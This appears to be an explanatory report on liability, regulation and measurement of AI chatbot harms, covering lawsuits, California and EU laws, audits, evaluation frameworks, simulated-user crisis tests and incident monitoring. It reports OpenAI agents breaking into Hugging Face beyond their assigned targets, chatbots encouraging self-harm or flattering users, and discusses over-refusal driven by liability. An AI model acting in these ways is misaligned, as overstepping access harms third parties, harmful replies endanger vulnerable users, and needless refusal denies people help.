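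OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a third party that OpenAI hadn't asked them to attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

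The case may test Reed and colleagues' suggestion that legal rules based on human foresight will become unworkable for agents. California probably doesn't need to show that anyone at OpenAI predicted this particular attack. It could argue that any competent developer would expect agents trained to break into computers to try breaking into the wrong ones, and would check that the agents were properly isolated. The October suits also cite the incident, and Iowa's has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

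### The rules in force and what they miss

Lawsuits mostly come after the harm, whereas legislation can set requirements beforehand. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and applies to chatbots that can keep up a humanlike relationship with a user. Operators must tell people that they're talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal conversations. They must also remind users they know are children to take a break at least every three hours, and take steps to keep sexual material from them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

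This law addresses the dangers in Garcia's complaint fairly directly. It does little for an adult who knows the companion is a machine and still withdraws from other people, and nothing for the victim of a scam. It also excludes customer service bots, so it wouldn't have helped Jake Moffatt when Air Canada's chatbot advised him on bereavement fares.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, which removes one of Character.AI's main defences. Claimants must prove that a defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, and the company then has to disprove it. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological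 harm, damage to property and the loss of private data.

The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or loneliness that no doctor would diagnose. Only individuals can claim under it, so the publisher that Google's AI Overview wrongly accused of running scams would have to use another law. The preamble also says that information isn't a product. Companies will probably argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is only information, and European courts will then have to separate the chatbot's design from its words, much as Conway had to.

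Incident reporting duties focus on much larger events. Since January 2026 another California law, SB 53, has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Many of these involve catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation wouldn't normally qualify. The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering ordinary user harm because it requires developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, including a death or serious harm to someone's health. But a company can report a death only if it learns of the death and connects it to its model, and gradual isolation or a small fraud will rarely be serious enough to count.

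### Outside auditors

An auditor can examine a company before anyone is hurt. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares AI developers with listed companies, which don't decide for themselves whether their accounts pass an audit. It supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to evaluate whether developers' safety measures keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits.

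The White House announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed, under a voluntary scheme, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors a month before those standards exist.

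An audit only partly removes the conflict of interest that Marple describes, because the company usually pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients and created a body to inspect the auditors. The AI companies' commitments will be worth much more if similar rules apply and the auditors are allowed to publish bad news. Audits that follow the FRONTIER Act's focus on catastrophe would also miss most of the harms in the families' lawsuits.

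In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements, including independent assessment and clear incident reporting. Its support weakens any claim that such rules are unworkable, although a large company can afford compliance costs that might bankrupt a smaller rival.

### Free speech

Character.AI's main defence was that the First Amendment bars lawsuits over harmful speech, as courts had found in earlier cases about music, films and video games. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive information. But she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output is speech, because it was unclear whether a human had made an expressive choice. FIRE, a free speech group, calls her analysis "cursory".

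Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) sets out both sides. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could forbid chatbots from recognising more than two genders. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh notes that *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide romantically, and he doesn't want juries deciding whether that was reasonable. He argues that writers shouldn't have to fear liability for what a tiny fraction of their audience does.

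Matthew Bergman, one of the families' lawyers, replies that a chatbot's output is "purely a process of statistical correlation" and conveys nobody's thoughts. This argument goes too far, since it would also leave a chatbot's answers about an election unprotected. The law professor Mary Anne Franks argues more convincingly that even if the output is speech, the Constitution does not protect some speech, such as threats and incitement, and some states make it a crime to tell someone to kill themselves.

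Shakespeare's play is also the same for every reader, whereas a chatbot can respond to signs that a particular boy is thinking of suicide and tailor its next reply to him. Rinkerman draws a similar contrast between a library book and a chatbot with a personality. The free speech objection is therefore strong against a law that bans a topic but weak against a requirement for a crisis procedure. The objection is hardest to judge when a jury awards damages because a chatbot was too affectionate.

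### Immunity for online services

Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, is a weaker obstacle to enforcement than it once seemed. In August 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously rejected Meta's and TikTok's claims that Section 230 made them immune from thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). A California state judge had rejected the same defence in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*).

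These companies mostly carry other people's posts, so a developer whose model writes its own replies has an even weaker claim to immunity. Section 230 could still protect a service that only hosts characters or images its users made with somebody else's model.

### Defensive over-caution

The law professor John McGinnis argues that strict liability could make society worse off by discouraging AI systems that do more good than harm. In a passage that JURIST quotes, he writes that courts see the person who was hurt but can't know all the benefits that happen out of sight. Suppose that letting a chatbot discuss self-harm leads fifty people a year to call a crisis line and makes things worse for two. The families of those two can sue, while the fifty who got help have no reason to go to court. A company trying only to minimize its legal bills will make the chatbot refuse to discuss self-harm.

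Defenders of liability can answer that most of these lawsuits also allege negligence, which requires only reasonable care. Even in product liability, many courts weigh a design's benefits against its risks, so evidence about the fifty would be relevant. Lawmakers could also give some protection to companies that pass a demanding audit. Some of the problem would remain, because a cautious company may settle, or make its model refuse, long before a jury hears about the benefits. Regulators who want to avoid this should require companies to measure over-refusal as well as harmful answers.

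### Lawsuits as a sample of harm

Court cases are a poor guide to how much harm occurs and what kind. Bond's review found more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm to people before 2 September 2026. On that day lawyers filed 30 more over a single shooting that had already led to several suits, so the total roughly doubled without anyone else having been hurt. Most of the earlier cases involved ChatGPT, but it is by far the most popular chatbot. The coordination petition cites a March 2025 report which found that about 72% of chatbot users had used ChatGPT.

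Lawsuits also miss much of the harm that reputation misses, because someone has to notice the harm and trace it to a company. Parents who unlock a dead child's phone may find the child's conversations with a chatbot, but a scam victim will probably never learn which model wrote the message. A legislature that based its priorities on court cases might therefore focus on suicide and do very little about fraud.

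Supporters of litigation can concede this, because a court doesn't need a representative sample to decide whether one company wronged one person. Lawsuits can also produce evidence that researchers can't get, since a judge can order a company to hand over its test results and internal messages. National Law Review suggests that this process may reveal which additional safeguards were feasible. But much of what the plaintiffs learn may stay secret if OpenAI settles with them, as Character.AI and Google did with Garcia.

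## Whether harm can be judged before release

Negligence law and the moral case for a duty on developers both depend on the assumption that a competent company can find out, before release, roughly how its product will affect people. Critics doubt this. They accept that a company can test a model thoroughly, but they think harm depends on who uses the model, their state of mind and how long they use it, and that tests of the model alone reveal little about these factors.

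The critics' best evidence comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK everyday medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a health website. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the group without them.

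The models could provide the right information, but much of it never reached the users. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, users first gave only part of the relevant information. The models' answers often included a correct condition along with wrong ones, and users struggled to pick it out. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

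These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. Still, the result suggests that a product isn't necessarily safe just because its model passes a medical exam. Companies could have foreseen the problem, since anyone who ran this trial before release would have discovered it.

### Lists of possible harms

A company has to decide what to look for before it can test for anything. In April 2025 Anthropic published a framework for this, meant to cover everything from fraud to biological threats and to complement its separate policy on catastrophic risks. Staff consider a product's possible effects along five dimensions:

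- *Physical*: bodily health and well-being.
- *Psychological*: mental health and cognitive functioning.
- *Economic*: money and property.
- *Societal*: communities, institutions and shared systems.
- *Individual autonomy*: personal decisions and freedoms.

For each dimension, Anthropic weighs factors such as likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, the technology's contribution and the feasibility of mitigation. It doesn't define these seven factors or say how to combine them. In a later account, Anthropic described the framework as a "structured lens" and not a formal grading system. That description is honest, because a score would suggest more precision than anyone has. But without a formal grading system, two teams could follow the framework and reach opposite conclusions, and an outsider would have trouble showing that either had applied it badly.

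Anthropic gives the example of its tool for operating a computer. Staff considered the programs it might operate and saw that banking software could expose people to fraud, while messaging tools could help with phishing or influence campaigns. They responded by setting stricter enforcement thresholds. A checklist is useful here because someone who has to fill in an entry for "economic" harm will probably think of fraud.

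NIST, the American standards agency, has a longer list for generative AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It names 12 risks, including "confabulation" (confident false statements) and "human-AI configuration", which covers excessive reliance on a system and emotional entanglement with it. Data privacy has its own entry, whereas under Anthropic's five dimensions a leak of somebody's private conversations would fall under psychological harm, autonomy or both, so a hurried team might miss it. However, NIST included only risks that already had evidence behind them, which makes the list less useful for a new kind of product. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is revising the original 2023 version, according to the framework's web page.

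*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) starts from harm that people had already reported. More than 25 volunteers drew on a repository of over 1,500 incidents and issues, and repeatedly classified the same cases to find where their definitions were unclear. The resulting taxonomy has nine types of harm and 69 subtypes. The types include damage to reputation, human rights and the environment, none of which is a separate dimension for Anthropic. The harm to the publisher that Google's AI Overview falsely accused of running scams would clearly fall under reputation.

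The volunteers also label each harm "actual" if public sources say it happened, or "potential" if the sources suggest it is reasonably likely. This labeling is useful, but it depends on someone having reported the incident, and Abercrombie and colleagues note that developers and deployers have little incentive to report incidents where no law requires it. A company will therefore probably learn more from such a taxonomy about deepfakes than about teenagers who gradually stop going out.

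### A memory feature for teenagers

Suppose a company runs a companion app with 300,000 teenage users. It wants to add a memory feature so that the chatbot can recall friends' names, family arguments and bad nights from earlier conversations. Users wouldn't have to repeat themselves, and the chatbot could notice that someone who sounds low today also sounded low last week. The figures in this example are invented.

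Staff begin with Anthropic's five dimensions of harm. Stored secrets could leak and expose a user to blackmail, which would be an economic and psychological harm. A chatbot that knows what a girl is insecure about could sway her decisions more easily, which would reduce her autonomy. The most obvious psychological harm is that a teenager comes to depend on the chatbot and withdraws from friends. The company would have to assess each of these harms, but dependence alone can show how the seven factors work.

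To estimate the *likelihood*, the company runs an eight-week trial with 4,000 teenagers, with their parents' consent, and gives the memory to a random half. It counts users as dependent if they spend over two hours a day with the chatbot and say they see friends less than before. In each group of 2,000, 40 users without the memory (2%) and 60 with it (3%) meet this definition. The memory therefore seems to add one percentage point, though with samples this small the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to two points. The two-hour threshold was also a choice, and a one-hour threshold might have given a different answer.

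*Scale* is mostly multiplication. One per cent of 300,000 is 3,000 additional dependent teenagers, with a plausible range of about 100 to 5,900.

An average can hide large differences between *affected populations*. If 200 teenagers in each half of the trial had no close friends when it began, and these groups account for 14 of the 20 extra cases, the increase is seven points for friendless teenagers and about a third of a point for everyone else. Staff must decide whether to release a feature that is nearly harmless for most users but harms the loneliest ones. More data would make the seven-point estimate more precise, but staff would still have to make that decision.

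The eight-week trial can't show what a year of use would do, especially when the chatbot remembers more each week. Some dependence will pass, but a fourteen-year-old who misses a year of friendships may find it hard to catch up. The company could run a longer trial, and has to judge how long is enough.

On *causality*, random assignment deals with the possibility that withdrawn teenagers use the memory more, but it doesn't settle what to compare the feature with. NIST points out that calling something harmful presumes a baseline that it makes worse. This trial compared the app with and without the memory. Compared with having no companion app, the damage might be greater, or smaller if the app helps some lonely users.

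*Technology contribution* is presumably how much the feature adds to what people could get elsewhere. The company may argue that rival apps already have a memory feature, so its users would find one anyway. That is true of some users, but every company could make the same argument, and then none would be responsible for a harm they produce together. Staff have to judge how much weight to give the argument.

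Finally, *mitigation feasibility* means what the company can do to reduce the harm. It could switch the memory off for under-18s, erase it every week, or keep only signs of a crisis. If its age check misses one in ten teenagers, 30,000 of them will still get the adult version.

If a company reduced all this to a single number by multiplying the likelihood of dependence by a severity score from 1 to 5, whoever picked the score would largely determine the decision. A severity of 4 gives twice the risk of a severity of 2, and nothing in the trial shows which is right.

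Given these results, the company should probably withhold the full memory from under-18s, keep the crisis notes, and run a longer trial. The main benefit is convenience, and the harm falls mostly on lonely children. Someone who gave more weight to those children's wish for a companion that remembers them could reasonably disagree. Both sides would at least know that they disagree about whose interests matter more, not about whether the increase is one point or two.

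### Three layers of evaluation

The memory trial studied teenagers as well as a chatbot. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued for this kind of testing in 2023, when most evaluations looked only at the model. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, borrowed an idea from safety engineering. Checking each part of a machine separately can work in a tightly controlled process, but it misses accidents that arise from the way the parts and the people interact. They proposed three layers of evaluation, each of which takes in more of the context. Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, added a view of who is best placed to work on each layer. For the memory feature, the layers might look like this:

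| Layer | Example of a question | Who is best placed to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the chatbot discourage a test user from seeing friends? | The model's developer |
| Human interaction | Do teenagers who have the memory see their friends less? | The app's developer and public authorities |
| Systemic impact | Do schools where the app is popular have more isolated pupils? | Governments, researchers and other outsiders |

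Evaluators can work on all three layers at once because the layers aren't sequential. A bad result in one layer doesn't guarantee a bad result in the next. For example, a chatbot might often say discouraging things about friends, but teenagers might ignore what it says.

Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by October 2023. About 85.6% assessed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. They found particularly few evaluations of harm to human autonomy, such as when an AI system uses someone's trust to nudge them into unsafe behaviour. The survey probably missed some evaluations, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much.

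Testing has since moved beyond the first layer, though unevenly. Bean's medical trial belongs to the second, as does some of the work companies do after release. Anthropic groups real conversations into broad topics to see how people use Claude, and has studied the emotional effects of that use. Its tests of how much a model would help someone build a weapon also come closer to the second layer than an exam does. But the pre-release tests Anthropic listed in August 2025 didn't include a trial measuring how ordinary users fare after talking to the model. In 2024 NIST found that testing still often relied on laboratory conditions and benchmarks, and warned that the results might not carry over to real use. OpenAI's checks failed to stop the flattering GPT-4o update.

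The third layer is the hardest to assess before release, because some effects appear only once millions of people use a product. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies, such as social media. A company can use these to identify which harms to worry about, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often those harms will occur.

### A test of companion apps in a crisis

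Some researchers try to get closer to real use by having one language model play the user while another system responds. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) uses this method to test how chatbots respond to people who are thinking about suicide. The researchers work at Singapore's media regulator and at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation.

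They wrote six personas, based on research into suicide in Singapore: a girl of 13, a boy of 17, a man of 19, a woman of 26, a man of 42 and a widow of 68. Each persona came in two crisis stages, *ideation*, in which the person has thoughts of suicide but no specific plan, and *planning*, in which they have a method or a time in mind. Clinicians treat the move from ideation to planning as calling for a different response.

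A language model played each persona in 20-turn conversations with eight chatbot configurations. Four came from companion apps: Replika and three Character.AI characters (Best Friend, Therapist and Bully Cheerleader). The other four were general chatbots: Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers kept ten conversations for each combination of the eight chatbots, six personas and two stages, for a total of 960.

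Another language model, GPT-5.4, then marked harmful behaviour in the replies with nine kinds of "red flags", such as glorifying suicide, shaming the user, or taking the place of professional care. A single reply could receive several red flags, and a conversation with five or more counted as *high-intensity harm*. Depending on the app and the persona, 30% to 100% of conversations with companion apps met this threshold at ideation, and 70% to 100% did at planning.

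Each of those percentages rests on only ten conversations. Three out of ten is 30%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anything from about 7% to 65%. The totals for each chatbot are more reliable because they combine 120 conversations:

| Chatbot | Conversations with high-intensity harm |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, three characters | 85.0% to 92.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
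| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The threshold of five flags is another judgement. Claude Sonnet 5 has the best result in the table, but 46.7% of its conversations contained at least one red flag and would have failed a standard that allowed none. Five mildly dismissive remarks also count for more under this definition than one reply that helps somebody carry out a plan, although that reply could be far more dangerous.

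A chatbot could recognise a crisis and still respond harmfully. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but had one of the highest rates of harm. Companion apps were often warm and attentive, but when users expressed suicidal thoughts, the apps referred them to crisis help in only 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for general chatbots. When the simulated widow said she was about to end her life, Replika replied as if she were going to bed. A company that tested only whether its chatbot detected suicidal language or sounded kind would have missed these failures.

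Liao and colleagues can't say whether the failures came from the models' training, the apps' instructions or another part of the design. They tested products that were already public, using the same screens as customers and without the companies' help. The companies could have run a similar test before release at modest expense, so they would struggle to argue that replies like these were unforeseeable.

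### What simulated users can't show

The replies in the Singapore test came from real products, but a language model wrote everything the users said, and people behave differently. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing airline and shop customers in 165 tasks with 31 language models playing the same customers. The simulated customers were too polite and too much alike. They gave all their details at once, and when the customer service agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else instead of complaining. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people, an effect the researchers call "easy mode". On a scale of 0 to 100 for resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators, and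 neither were models specially trained to imitate people.

The choice of simulator also affects the result. In another test with retail tasks, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could vary by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated users were also a worse substitute for some groups, particularly speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Both findings matter for the Singapore test, which used a single simulator and personas who sometimes wrote in Singlish, the local form of English. However, a nine-point shift would still leave most of the difference between Replika's 76.7% and Claude's 10.0%.

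Returning an item to a shop is very different from being suicidal, so these findings don't show whether the crisis results overstate or understate the harm. A real teenager may hide a plan that the simulated one describes in detail, and a chatbot that responds well to the stated plan might miss the hidden one. A real teenager may also get annoyed and close the app by the third reply, while the simulated user continues for 20 turns. The rates therefore apply to conversations like those in the test and don't estimate how many suicidal users an app will harm.

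Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated users predict what happens to people by repeating their medical trial with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people had. How well they did in each scenario was also unrelated to how well people did, so a company couldn't have used the simulation even to find out which symptoms its users would misjudge.

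Simulated users also have no life outside the conversation, so they can't lose sleep, drop a friend or feel better the next morning. A twenty-turn simulation may be enough to show that a chatbot handles a disclosure badly, but not whether someone would come to depend on it over eight months.

### Rare harms

Trials with real people can measure some of this harm, but not the gravest kinds. It would be unethical to have suicidal teenagers talk to a chatbot that might encourage suicide. Bean and colleagues gave participants written scenarios, partly to avoid putting ill people at risk, so their trial could not reproduce the fear and urgency of a real emergency.

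Ruling out rare harms also requires very large trials. If none of 2,000 participants suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 2,000, or about 450 of the companion app's 300,000 teenagers. This estimate uses the statistical rule of three, which puts the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval at roughly 3/*n* when there are no cases among *n* people. To be similarly confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, the company would have to test about 300,000 people, as many as all the teenagers who use the app, and find no cases.

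Before release, a company can often find out that a serious harm is possible, and sometimes that a particular design makes it more likely, but usually not how many people the harm will affect. That uncertainty is a reason to release in stages. NIST suggests field tests with large groups of users, and advises companies to set criteria in advance for switching a system off. The companion company could offer its memory feature to 10,000 adults first, and write down beforehand how large a rise in dependence would make it withdraw the feature.

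## How much harm chatbots do in use

Researchers can count reports of harm from public chatbots, but the counts are hard to interpret. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search the AI Incident Database, a public collection made up mostly of news reports. The search found two entries from 2024 in which chatbots had encouraged American users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them, and twelve from 2025. Chatbots may have become more dangerous, but many more people were also using them, and people may have become more willing to report harm. After the Garcia and Raine lawsuits, for instance, a journalist covering a suicide is probably more likely to ask whether the person used a chatbot.

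An invented example shows how much these factors can distort a count:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 20 million |
| People harmed per million users | 10 | 5 |
| People harmed | 100 | 100 |
| Share of cases that somebody reports | 10% | 40% |
| Reports | 10 | 40 |

The number of reports quadruples, although each user is half as likely to come to harm.

Something similar happened with driverless cars. American companies must report certain crashes to a federal regulator, which recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 reported crashes per million miles.

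No regulator collects comparable figures for chatbots. Public databases miss slow, private harms for much the same reasons as lawsuits do, and they also depend on journalists. They are most likely to include sudden, dramatic events in English-speaking countries.

### A framework for monitoring harm

Mengesha and colleagues borrow from epidemiology, which has long had to work with incomplete reports. Their method starts with a question in a fixed form: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. For self-harm, they fill these in as follows:

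- *Subject*: conversations between American users and chatbots.
- *Opportunity*: the user seeks support regarding suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- *Risk event*: the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them.
- *Timeframe*: a calendar year, here 2024 compared with 2025.

As this question is worded, harm means a bad response from the chatbot. A conversation can therefore count even if the user ignored the chatbot and was fine, but a suicide that followed a good response wouldn't.

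The analyst then estimates two totals for each year: exposure, which here means the number of conversations in which users sought this support, and harm, the number in which the chatbot responded badly. Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence for these estimates into four tiers:

- *Tier 1*: an authoritative source gives the figure directly, as with the car crashes.
- *Tier 2*: the analyst combines several partial sources.
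- *Tier 3*: experts suggest a plausible range.
- *Tier 4*: the analyst gives no estimate, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate. The direction of that rate and the direction of exposure together place the problem on one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
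| Escalating | Rising or steady | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or steady | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or steady | Measures for the people still affected |
| Receding | Falling or steady | Falling | Continue what is working |

A problem is unclassifiable if the evidence is too weak to show a direction. The labels describe direction, not size, so "mitigating" can apply to a harm that is large and still growing in total.

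### The self-harm case

Mengesha and colleagues first looked for a minimum number of cases. The language model that searched the AI Incident Database also estimated how many instances of harm each entry represented. It estimated two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of the increase comes from an entry about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts and an entry assessing chatbot characters that seem designed to promote harm. Neither describes a single event. Of the other ten entries, six describe individual people, three report safety tests, and one covers a warning from psychologists.

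A second source, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, gathers news articles automatically. It produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. The monitor can list one event several times, because articles that appear more than four days apart may become separate entries. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, the harm count was one for 2024 and four for 2025. Recorded harm therefore rose either fourfold or more than 5,000-fold, depending on the database and how the data were cleaned.

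Neither figure is much use as an estimate of the total, so the researchers built one from Tier 2 evidence:

1. They combined ChatGPT's published user numbers with estimates of its American share and of its share of chatbot traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly American chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. They applied an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That came to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
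3. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often chatbots responded badly: 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That came to about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, and the share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The final classification is *mitigating*, with medium confidence. To express the uncertainty, the researchers assumed that each harm total could be off by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5, then reran the classification many times with randomly varied totals. "Mitigating" received 58.6% of the weight, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

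The downward trend is more believable than the totals. The 60%, 20% and 8% figures come from tests on conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad responses, and the company warns that such error rates don't represent ordinary use. The total of 4 million bad responses is therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot. OpenAI also reports an improvement in ordinary conversations, which supports the trend.

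The yearly averages don't show when the improvement happened. Under the paper's assumptions, chatbots responded just as badly in July 2025 as in January 2024, and harm rose as use grew until GPT-5 replaced the older model in August. The estimate also treats every chatbot as if it were ChatGPT. Liao and colleagues' test of simulated users in crisis found much worse responses from Character.AI and Replika, so teenagers on those apps may have seen little of the improvement.

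The method works less well for deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues also tried it on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms and on deepfake scams, and could classify neither. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and hardly anyone reports a failed attack. Estimates of third-party harm are therefore even less reliable than estimates of user harm.

### OpenAI's estimates

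The 0.15% figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. The company used automated classifiers to estimate how many people show signs of three kinds of trouble:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, plans or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
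| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with *delusions*, which are false beliefs that a person keeps despite evidence against them. Mania is a state of extreme energy with elation or irritability. Some users appear in more than one row.

OpenAI gave only percentages. Futurism reported that WIRED applied 0.07%, the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania, to the 800 million weekly users Altman had announced, and got about 560,000 people. Futurism also reported that 2.4 million people confide suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, but 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million. If the share with signs of psychosis or mania had stayed the same, that would be about 630,000 people, but the share may well have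 changed. Psychiatrists writing in October 2026 were still citing the 2025 percentages.

The estimate includes people who use ChatGPT whether or not it has made them ill. According to the World Health Organization, about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, and other conditions also cause psychosis. A product with hundreds of millions of users would therefore have many users with psychosis even if it had no effect on anyone's mind. Some of the ChatGPT users with psychosis may be getting good advice from it.

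### False positives with rare events

Even as a count of users in trouble, the 560,000 could be far off. Nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT is not psychotic, so a classifier that wrongly flags a tiny share of them can produce more false alarms than true cases. The two scenarios below use invented numbers and assume that the classifier catches 90% of true cases:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
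| Weekly users | 800 million | 800 million |
| Users truly showing signs of psychosis or mania | 160,000 | 530,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 144,000 | 477,000 |
| False-positive rate among everyone else | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Wrongly flagged | about 400,000 | about 80,000 |
| Total flagged | about 544,000 | about 557,000 |
| Share of users flagged | 0.07% | 0.07% |

Both scenarios produce OpenAI's headline figure. In scenario A, almost three-quarters of the flagged users are false alarms, even though the classifier wrongly flags only 0.05% of the people who are well. In scenario B, about one in seven is a false alarm. Outsiders can't tell which scenario is closer to the truth because OpenAI didn't publish its classifier's false-positive rate. The company acknowledges the problem and compares it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

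*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such errors. The researchers had a language model flag messages in a set of chat logs where users expressed violent thoughts, then read every flagged message. They confirmed only 82 of the 133. The model did better with suicidal thoughts, where they confirmed 69 of 81. These logs came from people in serious trouble. Ordinary users express such thoughts far less often, so a larger share of the same classifier's flags would be wrong among them.

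Classifiers also miss cases, particularly when people use euphemisms or hide their thoughts, so the true number could be above or below 560,000. A company could narrow the range by having clinicians check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations, with the users' consent, and publishing the error rates.

### Studies of ordinary users

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two studies that looked beyond emergencies. In one, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. They compared a random sample of users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among voice mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

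Most people's conversations contained little emotion. Even among the power users, most rarely or never triggered any given classifier, while a small group showed signs of loneliness, dependence or affection in at least half their conversations. The researchers also followed about 6,000 power users over time. Most didn't change much, but a few became more emotional with ChatGPT and others less.

An average across all users would therefore reveal very little about the people most at risk. But the study covered only English conversations in voice mode, and the survey reached only people who chose to answer a pop-up on the website. The researchers also knew too little about users' lives to explain why some of them changed. Someone might confide in ChatGPT more often because of its design, or because their marriage has just ended.

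The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was an experiment. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

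By the end of the study, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Those who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but not how much people used the chatbot beyond the daily minimum, so heavy use may have caused loneliness or resulted from it. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the average changes could be due to the season or the holidays, as Fang and colleagues point out.

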